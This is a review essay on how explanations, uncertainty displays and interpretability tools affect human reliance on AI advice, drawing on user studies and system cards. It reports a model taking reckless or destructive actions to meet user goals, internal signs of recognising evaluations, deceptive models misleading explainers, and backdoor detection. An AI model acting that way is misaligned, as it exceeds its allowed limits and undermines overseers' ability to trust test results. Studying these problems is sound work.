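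The main early experiments used models that are now old, but they changed what researchers expected of explanations. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine models that predicted people's incomes from census data. Six used a model that added together a separate curve for each feature, so they could look at each curve. The other five used SHAP on a more complex model.

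The researchers had planted errors in the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at that age. Four of the 11 data scientists identified this problem. Only one noticed that three job categories were different names for federal employees. Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists and concluded that they trusted the tools too much. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Participants leaned towards deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious or the researchers had shown them nonsensical explanations, though more experienced people did this less. All 11 observed data scientists had a tool, so their results cannot show whether they would have found more or fewer errors without one.

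Making the model simple and visible did not solve the problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. In the first, the model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its formula or did not. Every version gave the same predictions for the test apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

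People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely, although the model was more accurate than they were. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the unusual apartments. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The formula, though a faithful explanation of the model, had therefore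 done harm by distracting people from the apartment.

Other early studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so they could score higher just by following it more often. In one test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone, the AI scored 87.0%, and people who saw its advice and explanations scored 74.6%.

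Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering the law-school admission (LSAT) questions whose results Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Participants who received help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when words supporting that answer were also highlighted.

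For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. But for book reviews, explanations helped people by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's errors on book reviews unaided, and so learned to rely on it less. A researcher also made explanations for the beer and book reviews by picking out the most convincing phrases by hand, but people who saw these did not score significantly higher.

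### Three studies with language models

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of comparison with explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-5. Both date from 2025 and newer models have since surpassed them, but they write far more fluently than the software in the early experiments. The participants were university students in science and engineering who earned money for each correct answer.

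In the first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed eight panels of shapes arranged by hidden rules, and students chose the missing ninth panel from eight options. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was either a rationale from Claude or an occlusion heatmap from a network trained on such puzzles.

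Students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, then barely changed, to 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the answer and 3.81 after the explanation. The explanations made students slightly more confident but not more accurate, though with only 27 students, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The screen showed the AI's past accuracy as about 76%, a rough average of the network's 87.9% and Claude's 62.5%, so students who saw Claude's answers had reason to trust them too much.

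In the second study, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten hard puzzles each. One group of 20 had no help. The other four groups all saw the AI's answer. One saw only the answer, and the other three also saw either a written rationale, a heatmap or the network's probability for each option. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten for every group. Students without help scored 24.6%, and the groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among the four.

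The third study gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each, again with an AI that was right on six. One group saw only ChatGPT-5's answer. The others also saw its written explanation, an expert explanation or its stated probability for each option. Here ChatGPT-5's explanations made a large difference. Students who saw them scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only the answer, and were the only group to beat the AI's 60%.

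Cohen and colleagues also measured how often students chose the AI's answer when it was right, and how often they found the right answer when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right on six questions in ten, the two rates determine the score:

*accuracy* = 0.6 × *right advice followed* + 0.4 × *wrong advice corrected*

The table shows the rates for the groups with exact figures. The accuracy of 57.0% is calculated from the formula.

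| Task | What students saw with the AI's answer | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT questions | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT questions | Language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT questions | Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
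| LSAT questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the LSAT questions, the language-model explanations were associated with higher rates of both following right advice and correcting wrong advice, so they did more than increase agreement with the AI. Students in that group still failed to correct 52.5% of the AI's errors. On the visual puzzles, the test across all four AI groups fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055), despite the seemingly large difference between 16.2% and 37.5%.

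The LSAT study's result is hard to interpret, partly because the study had no group without AI and so cannot show whether the AI's answer alone helped or hurt. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of errors, which suggests that one may be a copying mistake. The comparison with experts is not a fair test of who explains better. The expert explanations came from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who took arguments for the right answers from a preparation book and wrote the arguments for the wrong ones themselves. ChatGPT-5 was told to write a short note on every option and how it related to the question. Students could therefore read its notes on the options it rejected, which may have helped them as much as the quality of the writing.

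### Checking an answer and the cost of checking

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. In their central example, an AI highlights a path through a maze that takes a long time to solve. A person can trace the path in seconds, accept it if it is sound, and solve the maze themselves only if the path crosses a wall. Similarly, a person can check Einstein's birthplace by reading a highlighted sentence from a trusted source. But highlighted words in a film review don't let a person verify whether the review is positive, because a review can praise the special effects and still condemn the film.

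Even an AI that is usually wrong can help a person who can verify its answers. Suppose the person is right 80% of the time and the AI is right 10% of the time, but its explanations always let the person tell whether it is right. The person accepts the AI's answer in the 10% of cases where it is right and answers the rest alone, for an expected accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

The argument also implies that explanations will fail when people cannot use them to verify the answer. No explanation lets a judge verify that a defendant will commit another crime, because the outcome depends partly on chance and on events that have not happened. Even a visible flaw in the reasoning does not prove the answer wrong, as the analyst found with the camouflage. Some explanations may also be able to confirm an answer but not refute it. If the highlighted path through a maze crosses a wall, that route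 fails, but another may work.

To support their account, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's output in five, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. They judged that it did not in the other 24, and none of those showed a gain that clearly came from the explanation. The results fit their account closely, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public. Having independent judges classify them without knowing the results would be a stronger test.

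In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh effort against what they stand to gain when they choose whether to solve a task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. In their account, explanations reduce blind acceptance when they make checking the answer easy compared with solving the task.

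In one study, 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, highlighting the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In large mazes, which are hard to solve alone, people who saw the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate.

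Writing the same path as a list of moves ("left, left, up") removed the benefit, even though the list contained all the information needed to check the answer. When errors were made obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer.

In one experiment, participants also accepted fewer wrong AI answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned 1 cent. If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking every answer perfectly adds at most 20 percentage points of accuracy, which is worth 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one.

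The two accounts overlap, since Fok and Weld also write that an explanation can help by making an AI's output easier to verify. The other account adds that people who could check may decide not to. An analyst whose mistake could lead to deaths has a stronger reason to check than an online worker, but a deadline makes it harder for her to spare the time. Experiments with low pay and no deadline may therefore show people checking more or less than she would.

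### How well the accounts fit the new results

Both accounts seem to fit the contrast Cohen and colleagues found. An LSAT question and its explanation are both text, so a student can check the explanation against the passage for gaps. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, the student has to translate words into shapes and positions, much like following a list of moves through a maze. A heatmap of the puzzle shows where the network was sensitive, but not whether the chosen panel fits the pattern.

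But someone could have predicted the opposite for the puzzles, because a statement such as "each row gains one circle" takes little effort to check, and the puzzles were hard enough that an easy check should have been valuable. To test either account properly, researchers would need to measure how long people take to check each explanation before measuring its effect on decisions.

The expert explanations are harder to fit into Fok and Weld's account. They were also short texts, but the students who saw them scored well below those who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations. Fok and Weld had classified the expert explanations from the earlier LSAT experiment as not allowing verification, so their account can explain the new result only if ChatGPT-5's explanations did allow it. They may have, particularly if students compared the notes on different options, but nobody measured this separately from the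 students' scores.

Students may have left errors uncorrected because they could not find the flaw in an argument, or because they did not think the search was worth the effort. The studies paid every group the same for a correct answer, so they cannot distinguish between these reasons. They also cannot show that the type of task caused the contrast, because the two tasks used different models and explanations.

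### Making people think before they accept advice

According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), cognitive forcing comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. An AI system can ask users to answer first, or make them wait before it shows its advice.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that such steps significantly reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice compared with only showing explanations. In the third apartment experiment, people also corrected more of the model's mistakes when they first made their own estimate.

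Vasconcelos and colleagues note that forcing also made people in the 2021 experiment follow right advice less often. In the hundred-case example, only the AI was right in 24 of the disagreements, and only the person was right in 14. If forcing lowers the acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 45%, the person gains 2.1 right answers. But if it also lowers the acceptance of right advice from 80% to 70%, they lose 2.4, a net loss of 0.3.

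People also tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, so a hospital that chose software based on its doctors' preferences might reject the safer version. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. The people most likely to accept advice without thought may therefore gain the least. Forcing also takes time, as in the alien experiment.

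### Evidence for and against each option

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes an alternative to the usual design, in which a system recommends an answer and then justifies it. In what Miller calls evaluative AI, the person considers possible answers and the system supplies evidence for and against each, without necessarily recommending one. A doctor who suspects melanoma could see which features of a skin lesion support that diagnosis and which count against it, then do the same for a harmless mole. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions.

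The tool uses a quantity called the weight of evidence. A common form is:

*weight* = log₂ [Pr(feature | diagnosis is right) ÷ Pr(feature | diagnosis is wrong)]

Suppose an uneven colour appears in 60% of melanomas and 15% of other lesions. It is four times as common in melanomas, so its weight for melanoma is log₂ 4 = +2. If a smooth border appears in 20% of melanomas and 80% of other lesions, its weight is −2. For a lesion with both features, the weights cancel out if the features are independent. A doctor who sees both weights, rather than only a recommendation, can notice this conflict and decide whether she agrees that the border is smooth.

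*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared showing people evidence for and against possible answers with giving them a recommendation and with giving them explanations alone. People who saw the evidence for and against made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less, but they were slightly more likely than people given a recommendation to miss out on good advice. In an earlier experiment, Bansal and colleagues showed some people the arguments for the AI's two leading answers while still recommending one. This made people less likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, but it did not significantly improve their scores.

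Withholding the recommendation would also lead to worse results if the AI is right more often than its user and the user cannot judge the evidence. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for some purposes, such as making decisions at scale. Weighing evidence also takes more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends the approach for experts who face serious consequences and have time to explore the options. A hospital team discussing a difficult case may have that time, but the coalition analyst may not. She might do better with a recommendation for routine vehicles and the full evidence only for doubtful ones.

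### Reasons and uncertainty together

Tomsett and colleagues argued that decision makers need both explanations and uncertainty estimates. Some of the closest tests of this idea came from military human factors research in the 2010s. Jessie Chen, Joseph Mercado and colleagues studied people who direct several unmanned vehicles with advice from a software agent. They designed the displays around a model called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency. Its first level covers what the agent is trying to do, the second covers its reasoning, and the third covers what it expects to happen, including its uncertainty.

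In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants carry out missions by giving orders to robotic vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a second choice. Every participant worked with the agent at three levels of transparency, and the researchers measured performance, trust and workload.

*Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies with displays based on the same model. Greater transparency improved operators' performance and helped them calibrate their trust without necessarily increasing their workload. Trust rose as the display showed more, but it did not rise further when the researchers added information about uncertainty. Such information should raise trust in some plans and lower it in others, so this result need not be a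 failure. *Intelligent Agent Transparency: The Design and Evaluation of an Interface* (2016) describes a separate evaluation in which operators performed better when the display included uncertainty, although usability appeared to fall. As with cognitive forcing, a designer who relied on users' opinions might have removed a feature that helped them.

These results support giving people both kinds of information, but they may not apply to neural networks. A planning agent can list the factors it weighed, whereas a separate method has to reconstruct a network's reasons and may get them wrong. Each level of information also included the previous ones, so operators never saw uncertainty without reasons. Bansal and colleagues added explanations to a display that already showed confidence and found no significant gain. To find out whether reasons and uncertainty help more together than either does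 alone, researchers would need to compare four groups on the same task: one given both, one given neither, one given only reasons, and one given only uncertainty.

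## Tools that look inside the model and who can use them

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal components and computations that cause it. Its methods examine the states the network passes through between input and output, whereas heatmaps and written rationales do not trace these steps. Researchers built most of these methods for other researchers, and a decision maker may need a very different kind of result.

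### Reading a layer as words

A language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers, called an activation or internal state. A stack of layers revises this state step by step. At the end, the model converts the finished state into a score for every token it knows, and the scores determine which token comes next. The logit lens applies this last conversion early, to a state from the middle of the stack:

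*token scores* = *W* × *h*

Here *h* is the state at one layer and one token, and *W* is the table of numbers the model uses for its final conversion. Repeating this for every layer and token gives a grid of words.

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) give a model with 70 billion parameters the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". At layer 20, the model's internal state at the word "Tower" gives "France" the highest score and "Paris" the third highest. Hardly anyone would write "France" straight after "The Eiffel Tower", so these scores probably don't just reflect a guess at the next word. They suggest that the state already contains information about the tower's location.

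The grid does not show that the model uses this information to answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a decoded word is at most something a person can recover from the state. The final conversion is also designed for states in the last layer's format, and earlier layers may use a different one. A variant called the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, but it is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it can skip over intermediate steps. The newer Jacobian lens estimates how a state influences what the model later produces. It works best in the middle layers. Like the other lenses, it shows single tokens, so a reader who sees "photo" cannot tell whether the model is representing photography or photoperiodism.

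### Copying a state from one run to another

Activation patching tests whether a state affects the answer. It takes three runs:

1. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and the software saves its internal states.
2. The model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome".
3. The model runs on the Colosseum prompt again, but the software replaces one state with the saved state from the same layer of the Eiffel Tower run.

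Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 state from "Tower" to "um", the last of the four tokens that make up "Colosseum". The model then output "Paris", so the copied state was enough to change the answer in this context.

Researchers often measure how far a patch moves the output towards that of the first run:

*recovery* = (*patched score* − *Colosseum score*) ÷ (*Eiffel score* − *Colosseum score*)

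Suppose the score measures the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome", and it is +5 in the Eiffel Tower run, −5 in the Colosseum run and +3 after patching. Patching restores 8 of the 10 points between the two original scores, so the recovery is 0.8. Barez and colleagues warn that recovery can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it becomes unstable when the two original scores are close.

One successful patch does not show that the model stores the location only in that state, or that the same layer matters for other landmarks. To support a broader claim, researchers repeat the experiment across many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts. Patching also cannot show whether an answer is true. If the model had wrongly learned that the Colosseum is in Athens, the same patch might still change "Athens" to "Paris".

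### Sparse features and circuits

The individual numbers in a state are hard to interpret because one number may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the state as a combination of a few features from a large collection:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a feature, a pattern that the autoencoder learned in training, and each *a* is the strength of that feature in the current state. Training pushes most strengths to zero while keeping the rebuilt state close to the original. To label a feature, researchers read the texts on which it is strongest. The state at "Tower" might combine features labelled "Paris", "landmarks" and "iron structures".

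A feature's label is a summary of examples written by a person or an AI model, and it can be wrong. Training the autoencoder again from a different random start can produce different features. The state rebuilt from the features is also incomplete. If the features account for 90% of the variation in the original states, a rare warning sign could lie in the other 10%.

A circuit is a map of how particular components or features pass information to one another to produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe two tests for such a map:

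*necessity* = 1 − (*performance with the circuit disabled* ÷ *normal performance*)

*sufficiency* = *performance with everything else disabled* ÷ *normal performance*

Suppose a model names the right city for 80 of 100 landmarks. It gets 20 right when researchers disable the circuit and 60 right when they disable everything else. Necessity is then 0.75, because disabling the circuit loses 60 of the 80 correct answers, and sufficiency is also 0.75, because the circuit alone keeps 60 of the 80. The map therefore captures much of the behaviour but not all of it. If disabling the circuit also ruined the model's arithmetic, the map would not be specific to cities. These figures apply only to the landmarks in the test, and the model may handle other landmarks differently.

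### Different users and their questions

None of these results is advice yet. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should state who could act on a finding and how. In its example, a circuit method outputs "layers 7 and 9 interact together", but a radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features. The table adapts the paper's list of audiences and adds a question each might ask.

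| Person | Question | Internal finding that could help | Translation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Where does the model hold the information that separates Paris from Rome? | Patching results across many layers and prompts | Little, if the report describes the experiment fully |
| Engineer | Why does our product keep failing on one type of request? | A component that contributes to the failures | A change to make, and how it compares with simply rewriting the prompt |
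| Person deciding whether to release a model | Will the model behave as well in use as it did in tests? | A state linked to being in a test, and the effect of suppressing it | How often it appeared, how behaviour changed and what the search could have missed |
| Regulator | Can the developer support its claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability? | The results of a search for the relevant mechanism | A summary of the whole system that outside experts can check |
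| Professional facing one output | Does this X-ray finding depend on the lung or on something irrelevant? | The features that changed this output | Medical terms, and something to check in the time available |

It is especially difficult for a regulator to establish that a model has no dangerous mechanisms, because a search that finds none may only mean that the tools were too weak. Orgad and colleagues describe this problem as largely unsolved, even for models whose internals are public.

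A professional who has to judge a single output faces different obstacles. To patch the network that labelled an enemy vehicle, the coalition analyst would need access to a partner's system, a matching picture that differed only in its camouflage, and time to run the experiment. Engineers could do this work before the operation and give her a rule about which labels to doubt. A hospital could also use patching to test software before buying it. Orgad and colleagues cite work by Ahsan and colleagues suggesting that the method may reveal when a medical model relies too heavily on patients' demographic details.

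Software could also monitor the model's internal states and warn the analyst while she works. In a 2025 study cited by Orgad and colleagues, Huang and colleagues used internal mechanisms to identify failures on inputs unlike the training data. The second vehicle is such an input, because its camouflage was not in the training data. But the analyst would receive the result as another uncertainty estimate and would still have to work out what it meant and what to do about it.

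### Internal findings in system cards

People who decide whether to release or buy a model may read interpretability findings in its system card, where the developer describes the model and its tests. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic adds in the summary that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive".

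Anyone can read that sentence, but "aware" could refer to several findings. Researchers may have read a concept such as wrongdoing from the model's states while it acted, which might let a developer build an alarm. They may also have shown that changing those states changed the actions, which might let a developer prevent the behaviour. Someone who reads only that sentence can't tell which of these is possible, and may also imagine something like human guilt.

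In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says that it experimented with three practical tools: activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's states), attribution graphs (a form of circuit map) and sparse autoencoder features (described above). A researcher will recognise these terms. An executive can tell from the list that specialists looked inside the model, but not how much confidence their findings deserve.

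Even an ordinary word can mislead when it labels something inside a model. *White-Box Interpretability* summarises methods from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, including "emotion vectors", which researchers derived from the model's states as it processed stories about characters with particular emotions. Strengthening the vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions, while strengthening those for negative emotions reduced them. A manager who saw "positive emotion" on a dashboard would probably be falsely reassured.

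Other findings affect how to read the rest of the card. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog article about an Anthropic method for turning a model's internal states into text, reports that the text indicated "this is an evaluation" on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when its internal states show signs of a test, good test results are weaker evidence about ordinary use. The two percentages do not show that behaviour changed. To find out, researchers would have to suppress the signal and run the same problems again.

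*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later card, calls it thorough and honest about its limits but argues that it states some verdicts with more confidence than its methods justify. Many of the AI evaluators came from the same model family as the system under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. All of these cards come from one developer, and other companies may present internal findings differently. A plain sentence about an internal finding would be safer to use in a release decision if it came with the number of cases, the result of any intervention and the main alternative explanation.

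### A browser tool for non-experts

Lincroft and colleagues tried to make internal methods usable by people outside the field. They began with a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, none with a background in machine learning research. The students followed a programming notebook on the logit lens and then explored questions of their own.

Nine of the ten students who completed the exercise found something potentially interesting, but they struggled to turn a single prompt into an experiment. One student tested for gender stereotypes with a list that paired man with woman, king with queen and actor with actress, then ended with "pilot". "Steward" ranked highly in several middle layers, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student did not know how to draw a general conclusion from this. Another student produced more graphs than they could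 read. Several said they had no opinion of the method, or that they trusted it because of their contact with the organisers. Such contact is a poor basis for deciding how much to trust a method, because a friendly expert can make weak evidence seem as convincing as strong evidence.

The researchers then built PatchLens, a browser tool that shows the logit lens as a grid of words. Users patch a state by dragging it from one prompt's grid to another's. Lessons provide tested prompts and explain what each result means, because beginners might think the tool is broken when a patch changes nothing.

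In the main study, 61 online participants with no formal AI background used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a language model, in a single session. They then answered 13 questions about how such models work. The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, so it is unclear which tool taught more, though a large advantage for PatchLens is unlikely.

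Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Part of this difference may come from the lessons, which gave PatchLens users 18 examples and encouraged them to try their own. Transformer Explainer opened with a sentence already in place, so its users could explore without typing anything. PatchLens users also reported slightly less mental effort, with a median of 7 out of 10, compared with 8 for Transformer Explainer users.

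Users' confidence did not clearly match their knowledge. Both groups rated their own understanding similarly (3.45 out of 5 for PatchLens and 3.30 for Transformer Explainer), but PatchLens users answered 57% of the questions correctly and Transformer Explainer users 67%. The difference between a confident model and a correct one was among PatchLens users' weakest topics. Only two questions covered it, but a decision maker who missed this difference could be worse off for having seen the model's internal probabilities.

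The study tested learning, and participants did not have to accept or reject an AI system's advice. Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether such learning carries over to such decisions. In a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru, a short lesson on how a language model works and where it fails did not stop people from accepting wrong recommendations, and it made them ignore more of the correct ones. In a 2026 study by Clerc and colleagues, a two-hour workshop improved students' accuracy in judging a model's responses. The workshop may have helped because it was longer or because it taught students to question answers, but comparing two separate studies cannot establish the reason.

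### Judging interpretability by the actions it enables

Orgad and colleagues would judge interpretability research partly by whether people can act on it. They call research actionable if its insights lead people to take actions, outside interpretability itself, that they would not otherwise have taken. How actionable it is depends on concreteness, which is how precisely the researchers specify an action, and validation, which is how well they have shown that the action helps.

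A paper that says its results "could inform safety research" scores low on both concreteness and validation. A detailed but untested proposal for checking a scientific model is concrete but not validated. Methods for editing facts inside a language model score high on both when researchers specify the change and show that it works. The same criteria can apply to proposals for decision makers. A recommendation that radiologists get a second opinion whenever a certain feature is active in the model would be concrete, but it would lack validation until someone showed that it improved their diagnoses.

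The paper describes three kinds of barriers to useful research. First, incentives are poor because researchers can publish a new method without applying it, while reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found the work insufficiently actionable. Second, the research itself has weaknesses. Many studies use small models or examine predictions of a single token, and too few compare their methods with simpler ones. On a benchmark called AxBench, instructions in the prompt and ordinary retraining often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. Third, the methods require expertise and direct access to a model's internals, which developers of the most powerful models often keep private.

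Orgad and colleagues associate David Bau with the objection that nobody can know in advance which discoveries will become useful. They agree, and want the field to track usefulness without demanding it of every paper. Their own examples support Bau's point, since an exploratory account of how networks store facts later led to methods for editing those facts. Other critics say that safety should be the only goal, because insights that improve performance may also make AI systems more dangerous. Orgad and colleagues prefer a wider standard that includes users' needs, but they do not show that the gains would outweigh this risk.

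A third group doubts that interpretability can compete with simpler methods. Orgad and colleagues concede that evidence is lacking for many lines of research, but reply that the field is young. That is a reason to accept weak results for now, but the comparisons they call for with prompting and retraining would at least show whether the results improve.

There is some evidence that interpretability tools can help people find faults. Casper and colleagues organised a competition in which people used these tools to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a network misbehave) in image classifiers. People detected them 49% of the time, significantly more often than with methods that only use an existing set of images. Such a tool might help an auditor, but an auditor who found nothing would have little reason to declare the network safe.

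### Predicting what the model will do

Barez and colleagues propose a direct measure of whether an explanation helps people understand a model. Researchers ask people to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, and compare those who saw the explanation with those who did not:

*explanation utility* = Pr(correct prediction with explanation) − Pr(correct prediction without)

If people predict 60 of 100 outputs correctly without an explanation and 75 with one, the explanation's utility is 0.15. A fluent explanation that people like but that doesn't improve their predictions scores zero, and a misleading one that makes their predictions worse scores below zero.

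Average utility can hide how much an explanation helps people predict rare but dangerous failures. Suppose a model behaves normally in 95 of 100 cases and fails dangerously in 5. Someone who always expects normal behaviour is right 95% of the time but predicts none of the failures. An explanation that let them predict all five would have a utility of only 0.05. Researchers should therefore report how accurately people predict failures as a separate result.

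People who can predict a model's output may still make poor decisions with its help. In the first apartment-price experiment, people who saw the simple formula were better at guessing the model's price but worse at correcting its large mistakes. Explanation utility is therefore more relevant to an engineer, or to someone deciding whether to release the model, than to a professional judging a single output. Barez and colleagues also suggest measuring how much an explanation raises the share of errors people can fix. They warn that the results will depend on who takes part, since an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to a doctor.

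### AI systems as explainers of models

If internal findings need translation, an AI system might provide it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should help people understand it through conversation. The model would offer explanations without being asked, keep track of what the person knows, and adapt as a teacher does. The person would learn to predict the model's behavior better.

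The paper's examples are hypothetical. In one, a chess system finds that a player understands sacrifices but not complex positions, and sets puzzles that gradually teach her a strategy no human has used. In another, researchers talk to a model while they alter its internal states and ask it to describe the effects, as surgeons talk to an awake patient during brain surgery.

Conversation could solve a problem in the table of users, because it could present the same finding to an engineer as a proposed change and to a radiologist in medical terms. But the user must then decide how far to trust the explainer. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that models often cannot explain their own behavior accurately, that a deceptive model could mislead the user, and that methods which inspect the internals directly may suit high-stakes uses better. They hope that a deceptive model's account would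 contradict the evidence from its altered states. However, an account that matches the evidence could still be dishonest, and a contradiction could come from a model that has no insight into itself rather than from a deceptive one.

Using a separate system to describe a model's internal states reduces reliance on the model's own account. In Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, one part turns a state into text and another rebuilds the state from that text alone. The closer the rebuilt state is to the original, the higher the score. A written rationale lacks this check, but a good score for the whole text does not guarantee that each statement in it is true. The blog article on the method cautions that the text can contain false claims and can change depending on which layer the state comes from.

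Barez and colleagues describe a related failure in other systems that put internal states into words. Such a system may work out the original prompt and infer a sensible explanation from it, without revealing anything more about the computation. For example, given a state from the Eiffel Tower prompt, it might write "the model is recalling that the tower is in Paris", which anyone could have written from the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this problem to be severe and common.

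Testing a conversational explainer is expensive because each person asks different questions and receives different answers. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people for early tests and people for the final judgement. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) goes further by designing interpretable models for AI agents to read. It also uses language models to test them, and leaves the question of whether people would understand them to future user studies. An explainer that scores well with an AI reader may still be of little use to a doctor.

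People can check some explanations without trusting their source. To test an explanation that a vehicle classifier relies on camouflage, engineers can change the camouflage in a set of pictures and see whether the labels change. They can also have the explainer predict the classifier's labels for new pictures and count the errors. The coalition analyst cannot run these tests during an operation, so a fluent answer to her questions could raise her trust whether or not it is true.

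## Whether technical work needs the human sciences

Tomsett and colleagues concluded that AI researchers must work with specialists in HCI, psychology and social science. They did not spell out the reasoning step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

1. A tool improves decisions only if people change the right decisions because of it.
2. The tool's technical quality does not by itself determine whether they do.
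3. Researchers can discover what else determines it by studying people, tasks and settings.
4. Those discoveries come early enough, and hold widely enough, to guide technical work.

If all four are true, technical researchers need help from people who know how to make such discoveries. Each premise faces a serious objection.

### Taking the person out of the easy cases

The first premise assumes that a person makes the decision. A developer could instead let the AI system decide every case it is confident about and refer only the rest to a person.

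The best-known evidence for doing so is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis expresses each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that this shortfall did not appear when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

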